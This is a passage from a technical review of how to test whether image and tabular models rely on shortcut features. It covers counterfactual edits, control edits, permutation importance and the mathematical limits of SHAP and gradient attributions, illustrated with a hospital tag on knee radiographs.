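|---|---|
| Pasting an object | The paste hides what lay beneath, and its edges, shadows or sharpness may not match |
| Removing an object | The filler may look unnatural, and traces such as a shadow may remain |
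| Swapping the background | The object's outline, the match in lighting, a fringe of the old background |
| Masking a region | The block is a new visible feature, and its size gives away the size of what it hides |
| Inpainting a region with a learned model | The filler may contain whatever usually appears in such a place, including clues to the class |
| Rendering in simulation | Very little within the scene, but every image may differ from a real photograph |
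| Editing with a generative model | Anything that tended to accompany the requested change in the editor's training data, and fine texture across the image |
| Substituting words in text | Grammar, length, how common the phrase is, and sometimes the correct answer |
| Permuting a table column | The relation between that column and every other column |

Rendering images gives the tightest control over what changes between them. Alavi came close to this by using a program to add four cues to photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint striped pattern. Each cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. Because the program builds each image from known parts, it can reverse any combination of the cues without changing the animal. However, results from cues drawn on small pet photographs don't transfer to hospital radiographs.

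Text is harder to edit than it looks. A tester can replace "he" with "she" throughout a clinical note, but if the note mentions the patient's prostate, it still reveals his sex and now describes an unlikely patient. If the tester also deletes that mention, the edit may remove evidence of the illness the model was supposed to find. Alavi cites work by Joshi and He showing that automatic checks on edited text sometimes miss edits that change the content the label depends on.

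### Swapping backgrounds in photographs

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested how much image classifiers rely on the background behind an object. They grouped part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They used segmentation software to cut out each object, then pasted it onto a background from another image. In one test set, the new background came from an image of the same class, so a dog might appear on the lawn from another dog photograph. In another, the background came from an image of a randomly chosen class.

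Images in the same-class set have the same rough outlines and leftover fringes as those in the random-class set, but their backgrounds still suit the object. The difference in accuracy between the two sets therefore isolates the effect of the class information in the background much better than a comparison with the untouched photographs would.

A ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, trained on a larger set of images from the nine classes, had an accuracy of 96.3% on the original photographs, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. The difference between same-class and random backgrounds, 14.3 points, measures the effect of the background's class. Comparing the original photographs with the random backgrounds would give 20.7 points, but 6.4 of those come from the cutting and pasting and from losing the object's own setting. Across all the networks in the study, the gap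 between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 22 points.

Xiao and colleagues also trained two networks that provide a check on the measure, one on the original images of a smaller set and the other on versions with random backgrounds. The first network's accuracy fell from 73.8% on images with same-class backgrounds to 53.6% on images with random ones. The second scored 71.3% and 71.5%, so the gap almost disappeared when the background was useless for predicting the class during training.

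An accuracy gap differs from a flip rate because it subtracts the predictions that became correct from those that became wrong. For the network trained on the original images, randomizing the background changed predictions from right to wrong on about 35% of test images and from wrong to right on about 3%.

Masking an object can leave clues to what it was. To test backgrounds alone, Xiao and colleagues covered the object's bounding box with black or with strips of background. A network trained only on cut-out objects should have scored about 11% on these images by guessing, but it scored about 23%. Xiao and colleagues think it used the size of the covered box. They also decided against learned inpainting, because an inpainting model might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

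Those accuracy figures are for classifiers from 2020, but testers still use the design, with more attention to controls. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) puts cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random noise with a natural-looking texture, so that a result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice of "neutral" background. Alavi compares changing the type of background with swapping in another background of the same type, for the same reason that Xiao and colleagues built the same-class set.

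### Adding disease to chest radiographs

Testers can more or less cut the background out of an image, but they can't do the same with an enlarged heart. For features like that, they have turned to generative models that edit an image according to a text instruction. *RoentMod*, published in a journal in March 2026, is a detailed example. It used such a model to add one disease at a time to chest radiographs with no reported finding. The aim was to test whether adding a hernia, for example, would raise a diagnostic model's predicted probability of pneumonia.

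The researchers checked the editor before testing any model. Two radiologists, who did not know what the prompts specified, read 800 edited images and judged about 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the editor added what the prompt specified in 89–99% of cases. The researchers dropped the other two diseases.

The test used four publicly available diagnostic models and seven images per patient, the original and six edits. Probabilities from different models aren't directly comparable, so the researchers converted each one to a percentile among that model's outputs on the whole collection of patients, then took the median change. Every model's predictions changed in response to diseases that should not have affected them. Even for Ark+, the model that used such shortcuts least, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the tested findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

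Some of that is disease the images really show. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of images where the prompt had asked only for fluid in the lungs, and in 35–50% of the images prompted for each of the other diseases. A model that reports an enlarged heart on such an image may therefore be right. The researchers partly allow for this by also comparing the predictions with how often the radiologists saw each finding.

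The editing itself is harder to rule out as the cause of a changed prediction. Each pair contains a real radiograph and an edited one, so any trace the editor leaves appears only in the edited image. Two of the models tended to report fluid in the lungs whichever disease the editor had added. A shortcut would produce that pattern, but so would a faint texture that the editor leaves on every image. *RoentMod* acknowledges that there may be changes no human reader can see. Retraining gives some evidence that real shortcuts were involved. A new model trained on real and edited images together mostly stopped reacting to the wrong disease, and did better on real images from other hospitals for five of the six findings.

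Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, measured how often such editors make unrequested changes by giving five of them the same 2,400 requests. Three earlier editors, which they reran themselves, made unrequested changes in 7.0%, 8.0% and 9.0% of cases, while their own editor did so in 0.8%. These rates affect how to interpret a flip rate like the hospital's, because an editor that alters something else in 7% of images could produce a 6% flip rate even if the tag had no effect on the model's output.

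Much of the improvement comes from a simple step at the end. The editor proposes a new image y, and software then copies the original x back everywhere outside a mask A:

x′ = (1 − A) · x + A · y.

Copying the original pixels outside the mask makes the two images identical there. When Afaq and Raza skipped this step, unrequested changes rose from 0.8% to 4.1%. Copying doesn't guarantee that the mask is in the right place or that the edit inside it is clean. When a tag is in a known corner, the tester can draw the mask by hand.

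Results can also depend on the instruction's wording. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that, with one text-driven editor, a small change in wording could determine whether the edit worked. A tester who tries several prompts and keeps the one that changes the model's output most is no longer measuring a typical effect, so testers should choose the prompt before running the model being tested.

Incomplete removal of a feature can be mistaken for evidence that the model uses a correlated one. *PRISM* (2025) describes an editor that erased tubes and other medical devices from chest radiographs, after which a classifier still detected devices. According to the paper, the classifier was probably responding to the lung disease that tends to accompany them. A faint remnant of the tube would have the same effect, so the classifier's output alone can't show which explanation is correct.

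### Is the model reacting to the feature or to the edit?

The main objection to all these tests is that the edited input may be off-distribution. For example, if a network was trained only on printed tags, a pasted tag can have a hard edge that never appeared in the training data. The network's response to that edge may be unrelated to how it processes tags.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) makes this argument for tabular data. It criticizes permutation importance, which shuffles one column, as Fisher and colleagues' model reliance does, and measures how much the model's error rises. If a table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

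They show the effect with a simulation in which the right answer is known. The outcome depends on x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 200 such points. Near the data, its predictions follow x₁. But the data contain almost no cases where one feature is high and the other low. There, the trees base their predictions on the nearest training points in either direction, so the predictions vary with x₂ too. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into that region, which makes x₂ appear important.

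In a larger simulation with ten features, two correlated features ranked above three others with the same true effect, for both random forests and neural networks. The order was correct for a linear regression, because a straight line extends predictably beyond the data.

The forest's predictions change with x₂ in the empty region, so by the definition f(x′) ≠ f(x) the forest does rely on x₂ there. But shuffling is misleading about the process that generated the data and about what the forest uses on ordinary inputs. Whether the empty region matters depends on the claim. If the network responds to the tag in a strange radiograph, that refutes the hospital's claim that the network *never* uses the tag, but it is irrelevant to a claim about only the hospital's own patients if they could never produce such an image.

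An input that never occurs in one setting can also occur in another. A hospital that tags only arthritic knees will not produce a tagged healthy knee, but a clinic that tags every patient will, and it needs to know how the network responds to one before buying the network.

Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing the feature's new value from its distribution given the other features, or retraining the model without the feature. Retraining produces a different model, so it can't show which features the finished knee network uses. Conditional drawing keeps the inputs realistic, but its scores shrink when features are closely related. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that the conditional score is proportional to β² · var(xⱼ | the other features), where β is the feature's coefficient. If the narrowing of the joint predicts the tag perfectly, that variance is zero, and the test misses the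 case the hospital most needs to catch, because the tag scores zero even if the network uses nothing else.

### Control edits

A better reply for the finished network is to make edits that leave the feature alone and see how much the output moves anyway. For the tag, the tester could run these on the same 1,000 radiographs. The numbers are again invented:

| Edit | Flips | What a high count would suggest |
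|---|---|---|
| Save the file again, unchanged | 1 | The network is sensitive to compression |
| Paste a blank box where the tag would go | 11 | Any bright patch in the corner matters |
| Paste a tag with meaningless letters | 14 | Any lettering matters |
| Paste the hospital's tag | 60 | |

Most of the 60 flips now look like a response to this hospital's letters. If the meaningless letters had flipped 58 grades, the network would still have a problem, but with lettering in general, and replacing one hospital's tag with another's would not reveal it. Subtracting the control count from 60 gives only a rough correction, because an artefact can prevent a flip as well as cause one.

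Control edits also work with generative editors. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed objects from images and measured how far a model's answer probabilities shifted. For 500 images, it also ran the same editor with an instruction to leave the content unchanged. Removing objects shifted the probabilities by 0.061 more than this control edit did, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.042 to 0.081). The difference was almost the same when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

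An empty edit, which instructs the editor to change nothing, shares only some of the artefacts of a real edit, because it doesn't make the editor invent what was behind a removed object. Alavi therefore uses what he calls a same-operation placebo, such as replacing the background with another of the same type. He adds that testers often pick images with unusually extreme scores, which any large edit tends to change.

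Testers can also check the edits directly. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the target object automatically, then requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. It aligns the original and edited images before comparing them, since editing sometimes shifts the whole picture slightly.

By having people inspect a random sample of the pairs, the tester can estimate how much the faulty ones could affect the flip rate. Suppose 5% of the hospital's edits changed something besides the tag. If every faulty pair flipped, the flip rate among the sound pairs is (6 − 5)/95, or about 1.1%. If no faulty pair flipped, it is 6/95, or about 6.3%. Alavi uses the upper figure in a statistical guarantee, with a margin for the size of the inspected sample. The lower figure is the one to check before concluding that a network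 reads the tag, and here it is uncomfortably close to zero.

### SHAP and deletion scores have the same problem

The off-distribution objection also applies to interventional SHAP. Apart from the patient's own radiograph and the reference case, its inputs are hybrids of the two that may not correspond to any possible patient. Conditional SHAP avoids this in principle, but it can assign importance to features the model doesn't use.

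The objection also applies to deletion-based scores. These include occlusion and a common check on saliency maps that blacks out the highest-scoring pixels and measures how quickly the model's confidence in its prediction falls. Both run the model on images with masked regions, and the model may be responding to the masks rather than to the loss of what they cover.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, go further and say that extrapolation errors appear in every non-trivial measure of a variable's importance. Hooker and Mentch exempt gradient saliency and LIME because both study the model close to real data. That is fair for a gradient at the actual input, but doubtful for LIME on images, which replaces whole patches with an average colour.

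So a hospital can't avoid the objection by using attributions instead of a counterfactual test. The counterfactual test does have a practical advantage, because each result comes from a specific pair of images that people can inspect, and the tester can add a control for any artefact they notice. A SHAP score averages over many hybrids that people don't usually inspect.

### Attributes that can't be changed alone

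A person's sex and age affect the size, shape and density of the bones in a radiograph, and often which diseases are present. An edit that makes a knee look twenty years older has to change features that a network should use to grade arthritis, so there may be no image that differs from the original only in the patient's age.

Generative editors have similar trouble with faces. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes how one common kind of edit changes hair colour, gender and makeup at once when a classifier has learned a cue entangled with all three. If the prediction then flips, the tester can't tell which of those changes mattered. The paper's method separates the concepts, which helps with makeup and hair colour, but no editor can separate an attribute from the changes it causes.

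Pairs of real images don't solve this either. A patient's knee at 70, for example, has had twenty more years of use than it had at 50. Afaq and Raza trained their editor on radiographs of the same patient at different times, and they point out that such pairs can also differ in posture, breathing and treatment.

The tester can respond by narrowing the claim. If a loan model has a column for sex, the tester can change only that column. The result will support a claim about the column, but not the claim that the model ignores sex, because occupation, first name or shopping history may carry the same information. Alternatively, the tester can change sex and the features associated with it together, list every change, and report the result as their combined effect. For a claim about sex or age itself, comparing real men and women with the same diagnosis may be more informative, even though it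 requires causal assumptions.

### Features and values that nobody tried

A counterfactual test covers only the features someone named and the values someone tried. The hospital's 1,000 pairs, all with the same letters in the same corner, provide no evidence about the metal clip a technician sometimes leaves on the cassette.

A counterfactual test can miss the input values that affect a model most. Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 14 percentage points of accuracy when objects were placed on random backgrounds. When they searched for bad backgrounds instead, they found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background fooled it on up to 52% of non-insect objects. An average over random values is the right figure for ordinary use, but a search is needed to find out what could happen if an adversary chose the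 background or a new hospital printed the worst possible tag.

Testers don't have to think of candidate features themselves, because a saliency map or the model's mistakes can suggest them. Alavi's procedure compares images that the tested model gets wrong or nearly wrong with images it gets confidently right. One model describes both groups in words, and another proposes edits based on the differences. The procedure then tests these edits against placebos as usual. When given a ready-made library of exact edits for each benchmark, it picked the right ones. When a generative model made the edits from scratch, retraining on the edited images beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than retraining with the exact edits.

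Alavi's guarantee, like that of any other test of this kind, covers only the family of edits that the tester used, applied one at a time. It does not cover shortcuts outside that family. Combinations of edits need separate tests because a network that can recognise the hospital from either the tag or the scanner's border may show no change when the tester removes only one of them. The number of queries needed to test combinations grows quickly.

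## What mathematics shows about inferring reliance from attributions

Suppose a network labels a knee "severe" based on two marks on the film, the hospital tag x₁ and the scanner's border x₂, each absent (0) or present (1). Under an "and" rule, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the output is 1 only if both marks are present. Under an "or" rule, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the output is 1 if either mark is present. Both rules output 1 for the patient's film, which has both marks, and 0 for the baseline, a film with neither.

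SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each mark a score of ½ under both rules. For Integrated Gradients, the derivative with respect to x₁ at the point (α, α) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is α under "and" and 1 − α under "or", and both average ½ along the line. For each order of adding the marks, SHAP gives all the credit to the second mark under "and" and to the first under "or". Averaging over the two orders gives each mark ½ under either rule.

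| For the film with both marks | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients score of each mark | ½ | ½ |
| Gradient for each mark | 1 | 0 |
| Change in output when the tester erases one mark | 1 | 0 |
| Change in output when the tester erases both | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who sees only the SHAP scores can't tell these networks apart, although erasing the tag changes the diagnosis in only one of them. Under "or", a counterfactual input test that erases one mark at a time misses both marks. SHAP assigns credit to both, so here it is better evidence of which features the network uses.

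### Necessary marks and sufficient marks

A feature is necessary for an output if changing that feature alone would change the output. It is sufficient if having it guarantees the output whatever the other features do. On the patient's film, each mark is necessary under "and" but not sufficient, while under "or" each is sufficient but not necessary. With two features, SHAP averages one comparison that bears on sufficiency with one that bears on necessity:

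φ₁ = ½ · [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ · [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)].

The first bracket is the effect of adding the tag to a film with neither mark, and the second is the effect of erasing it from a film with both. Their values are 0 and 1 under "and", and 1 and 0 under "or". The average is 1/2 in both cases, so it doesn't show the difference, even though the software has already computed both brackets and could report them separately.

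A tester can make the same two comparisons by adding the tag to some films and erasing it from others. Adding it to a film with neither mark reveals the "or" rule, but this works only if the films vary enough. If the scanner prints its border on every film, the tester has to erase both marks together to see any change.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use definitions that extend this to any number of features. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, meaning that no feature can be left out. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change. Under "and", the only abductive explanation is the pair of marks, and each mark alone is a contrastive explanation. Under "or", each mark alone is an abductive explanation, and the only contrastive explanation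 is the pair. A test that changes one feature at a time can find only contrastive explanations with a single member. With 20 candidate marks, this test takes 20 edits per film. Testing every pair takes 190 more, and testing every combination takes over a million.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model never uses, as it did with body mass index in the mortality model. The same thing happens with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ when x₂ always equals x₁ in the data and each value, 0 or 1, is equally likely. For the input (1, 1), Janzing and colleagues compare the two ways of filling in missing features:

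| Features kept | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for x₁** | **½** | **¼** |
| **Score for x₂** | **0** | **¼** |

The Shapley value guarantees that a player who contributes nothing gets a score of zero, but Janzing and colleagues point out that this guarantee applies to the payoff v, not to the model f. Under the conditional payoff, learning x₂ reveals x₁, so x₂ contributes to v even if f ignores it. A non-zero conditional score therefore doesn't show that the model depends on the feature.

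Defenders of the conditional version accept this but say their version answers a different question, which Sarpong and Commey describe as how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature. That question is natural for someone studying which variables predict others.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that sets features by intervention but lets the change spread to other features along real-world causal links. The scores in the example then depend on facts outside the model. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal 1 too, and both features score ¼ again. If a common cause drives both, setting x₂ does not affect x₁, and the scores are ½ and 0. Including real-world effects may suit a doctor deciding which condition to treat, but in the first case it again gives credit to an input that the model ignores.

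If an exact interventional score isn't zero, the model depends on the feature, but a score of zero doesn't rule out dependence. A nonzero score means that changing only that feature changed the output for at least one of the hybrid inputs used to compute it. The model may still depend on the feature only for hybrids that no patient could produce.

### A score of zero for a feature the model does use

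The reverse inference fails, even with scores for every patient. Here is a contrived network for the hospital where half the patients have both a narrowed joint and a tag, and the rest have neither. It outputs 1 if the joint and the tag agree and 0 if they don't. All the patients get 1, so the average is 1. If SHAP keeps only the tag and draws the joint from the reference patients, they agree half the time, which gives ½. The same goes for keeping only the joint. The tag's interventional score is then

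½ · (½ − 1) + ½ · (1 − ½) = 0

for every patient. Yet adding or erasing the tag changes the output from 1 to 0 for every patient, which is a flip rate of 100%.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a stronger case. Their data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the model's output varies with x₁ even among points on the ring. SHAP also runs the model off the ring, where no data lie, so they used an optimisation program to choose outputs there that made x₁'s score zero at every data point. Practitioners often average absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with low averages. The example shows that even an average of exactly zero doesn't justify dropping a feature.

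Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a way to fix this problem. They define the extended support as all combinations of feature values that occur separately in the data, whether or not they occur together. A model ignores a feature throughout the extended support if and only if the feature's interventional SHAP score is zero at every point there. In the contrived network, the extended support adds tagged healthy knees and untagged arthritic ones. The tag's SHAP score is −½ on both, which shows that the network depends on the tag.

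The practical version for tabular data is to shuffle each column separately and compute Kernel SHAP on the shuffled table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average attribution for a feature then limits how much removing it can affect the predictions, even if Kernel SHAP approximates the exact values poorly. This is the best mathematical support SHAP has for a claim of non-reliance. However, it depends on inputs that may be off-distribution, and it suits tables much better than images, since shuffling every pixel separately across a set of radiographs would produce noise.

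### The highest score for a feature that can't change the prediction

Marques-Silva and Huang object to SHAP even when the scores are exact and every combination of feature values is equally likely. Their main example is a decision tree with four yes/no features that outputs 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0, and changing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone would flip it to 1. Changing x₁ makes no difference as long as the other three stay at 0, so they call x₁ irrelevant to this prediction. But SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.172 and the others −0.120 each, so x₁ has the largest score in absolute terms.

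This is because SHAP also averages over inputs on which x₁ matters. For example, changing x₁ in the input (0, 0, 0, 1) flips the output. Having x₁ = 0 makes an output of 1 possible, which raises x₁'s SHAP value even though the output for the input being explained is 0.

To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang went through all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. Each function has 16 inputs. The last column below divides their counts by the total number of function-and-input pairs:

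| What happened | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature had a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6 |
| An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature scored zero | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature had the largest score of all | 1.9% | 0.16 |

The figures per function look worse because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. Failures as severe as the one in the decision tree are rare, but wrong rankings are not. These figures cover all possible functions, and no one knows how closely trained models resemble functions drawn at random. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports a more favourable result for a classifier trained on the parity5+5 dataset, where the only irrelevant feature scored lower than several relevant ones.

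*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that SHAP and relevance are just different measures, because earlier advocates of SHAP had promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of 0. This holds for SHAP if "no influence" means that the feature never changes the model's output for any input, but not if it refers to one person's prediction, which is how a patient would probably understand it. The mathematics of SHAP is therefore sound here, but it is a mistake to assume that the feature with the largest score is the one whose change would matter most to this patient.

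Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, trace the problem to the payoff v and keep the Shapley formula. They propose several new payoffs based on whether the prediction stays the same rather than on the average output, and they report that the resulting scores avoid every known case of this kind. They also suggest a change to the SHAP software that removes some of the problems with almost no loss of speed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) implements scores with a payoff modelled on voting, in which a set of features is worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the decision tree, only sets containing all of x₂, x₃ and x₄ are worth 1, so x₁ scores 0 and the others score ⅓ each.

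That repair doesn't distinguish "and" from "or". Guaranteeing the output takes both marks under "and" but only one under "or", yet each mark still scores ½ in both cases. A different payoff can stop irrelevant features from outranking relevant ones, but one number per feature still can't show whether the feature is necessary, sufficient or neither.

### Can any way of interpreting the scores work?

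Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a large class of models, no rule for interpreting the scores can avoid errors like those in these examples. They treat the auditor's problem as a hypothesis test about one input x and one feature j. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays the same while the tag's strength varies within a distance δ of its actual value, and the alternative might be that the output changes by at least ε. The auditor sees nothing about the model except the attributions, and may use any rule, including one that involves chance, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

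Specificity is the probability that the rule accepts the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take both for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. An auditor who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, and one who always rejects gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. For guesses like these, the two always sum to 1. Theorem 3.3 states that for every attribution method that is complete and linear, and for every rule,

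specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule is sure to detect at least 90% of the networks that respond to the tag, there is a network that ignores the tag but that the rule will flag at least 90% of the time. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its actual value, and the baseline sometimes falls outside the range being tested. If the baseline is the training data, a single training case outside that range can be enough. Second, for whatever behaviour the auditor is testing near x, the class of possible models must contain models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

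The first assumption excludes some cases that matter to the hospital. If the baseline is the same film with the tag erased, and the question is how erasing the tag changes the model's output, then the baseline is part of the range being tested, and completeness makes the score equal to that change. The theorem also doesn't cover features with only two possible values, although the "and" and "or" rules show that attributions can mislead for those features too.

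### Why the proof works

If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, linearity allows us to score each function on its own. Completeness then fixes the score of feature j as

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

the function's value at the actual input minus its average value at the baseline. Nothing in this formula depends on how the function behaves just to either side of xⱼ.

Let the tag's strength be 1 on the patient's film and 0 at the baseline, and suppose that the auditor wants to know what happens between 0.8 and 1.2. Here are three networks whose outputs follow straight lines between the strengths shown:

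| Network | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score for the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Network A ignores the tag and network B responds to it, but both get a score of 0. Any rule based on the score must therefore reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, h, for both. Network A limits specificity to at most 1 − h and network B limits sensitivity to at most h, so their sum can't exceed 1. The general proof does the same for any two behaviours, keeping each one unchanged within the tested range and changing the slope outside it until the scores match.

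Networks A and C show the opposite problem. They behave identically throughout the tested range, but A scores 0 and C scores 1. So we can't infer from a score near zero that a feature has no effect. The clinical-trial analysis that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise used that inference. A high score also doesn't show that a modest change to the feature would have any effect.

### Gradients and very small changes

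The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient perfectly separates models whose output changes by more than δε from models whose output changes by at most half that. However small the change, SHAP and Integrated Gradients do no better than guessing on the same task, because their scores depend on a distant baseline.

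How small δ must be depends on the model. The proposition refers to a whole class of models, but the proof chooses δ for one model at a time, and no single δ works for every differentiable model. For example, f(x) = 0 and f(x) = Kx² both have a gradient of 0 at x = 0, but moving x from 0 to δ changes the second function by Kδ², which grows without limit as K increases. A single δ does work for a whole class if there is a known limit on how sharply its models curve.

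*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that remain plausible. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees, and gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. This limits how far anyone can generalise from a counterfactual result, but it doesn't undermine the result for the film that was tested.

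### Experiments on trained networks

Under the theorem, the scores could still work for networks produced by training. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets. Five were tabular (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria, and the age of abalone) and three were image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects). They took 20 test examples from each dataset.

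The researchers tried to predict two things from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs: whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output on average, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. To get the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example with that one feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range.

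SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of all zeros usually did worse than one with every feature at its minimum. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on only some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

The tabular results are more useful than the image results because a column such as income is something people would name and vary. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers sampled only ten pixels at a time. A hospital tag covers hundreds of pixels, and someone examining a saliency map looks for a bright patch over the tag. The researchers also had to approximate SHAP for images by covering groups of pixels, then compare the scores with the effect of changing one pixel slightly. The image experiments therefore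 provide little evidence about whether a bright patch over a tag indicates reliance, although the theorem itself extends to groups of features.

### The cost of querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead. Their guarantee requires a Lipschitz condition, which means that moving the input by a distance d can't change the output by more than L · d, where L is a fixed constant. Without such a limit, a network could respond to a tag at only one exact strength, and no finite number of queries would be sure to find that strength.

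The tester picks n altered inputs at random, with each of p features raised by up to δ, and rejects the null hypothesis if the output rises for any of them. This never raises a false alarm about a network that ignores the features. For a network whose output rises by at least ε somewhere in the range, Theorem 5.1 and its extension to several features give

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ.

The paper's example has ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, with L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%. Each query has a 0.4¹⁰ chance, or about 1 in 9,500, of landing close enough to the peak in the output to detect it. The paper's estimate for 90% sensitivity is roughly 20,000 queries, and the formula gives about 22,000.

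The formula is too optimistic in the worst case, when the output is highest at a corner of the range being tested. The proof draws a cube with sides of 2ε/L around the highest point and assumes that the whole cube lies within the range. At a corner, only half of each side does, so 2ε/(Lδ) has to become ε/(Lδ). The probability per query drops to 0.2¹⁰, and 90% sensitivity takes about 22 million queries. A regular grid avoids this problem. With three evenly spaced values for each pixel, every point in the range is close enough to a query that 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries are certain to find the peak.

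Either way, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no choice of queries can avoid this in the worst case. The same grid over 20 pixels would take about 3.5 billion queries. But the hospital can treat its tag as one feature that runs from absent (0) to full strength (1), instead of varying each pixel separately. If L = 1 and the hospital cares about changes of 0.05 or more, 11 evenly spaced strengths are enough for each film, or 11,000 queries for 1,000 films. If it only cares whether the tag is there, each film takes two queries.

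L is hard to determine. Querying a network can establish a lower bound on how fast its output can change, but not an upper bound. A hospital without a proven upper bound has good evidence about the strengths it tried and weaker evidence about those in between.

### What defenders of SHAP can say

The worst-case theorem shows that every rule fails on some model, but not that trained networks tend to be such models. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that attributions do recover the behaviour of linear models, and that extra knowledge about the data or the training could make them work for other models. They also give an average-case result for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear score at x = 1 has the opposite sign from the slope in at least a quarter of cases. With n = 2, a = 1 and a baseline whose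 mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6, the score is −0.6 although the slope is +1. Failure therefore doesn't require elaborate models, but this distribution of models is artificial.

Another possible response is to give up completeness, since the proof depends on it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) does so for a different reason, arguing that completeness is too restrictive. It keeps only linearity and builds scores for complicated models from scores for very simple ones. The theorem doesn't apply to such a method, but the method would still need evidence that its scores reveal reliance.

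Defenders of attribution methods can also reject the standard Bilodeau and colleagues use, which is whether attributions predict the effect of changing a feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* instead judges attributions by whether the feature is statistically associated with the thing being predicted. Suppose that x₁ is the disease signal plus the scanner's brightness, and x₂ is the brightness alone. A model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂, so it uses x₂ even though brightness has nothing to do with the disease. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all give x₂ some importance, which is wrong by the association standard but right as a measure of feature reliance, because changing x₂ changes the output.

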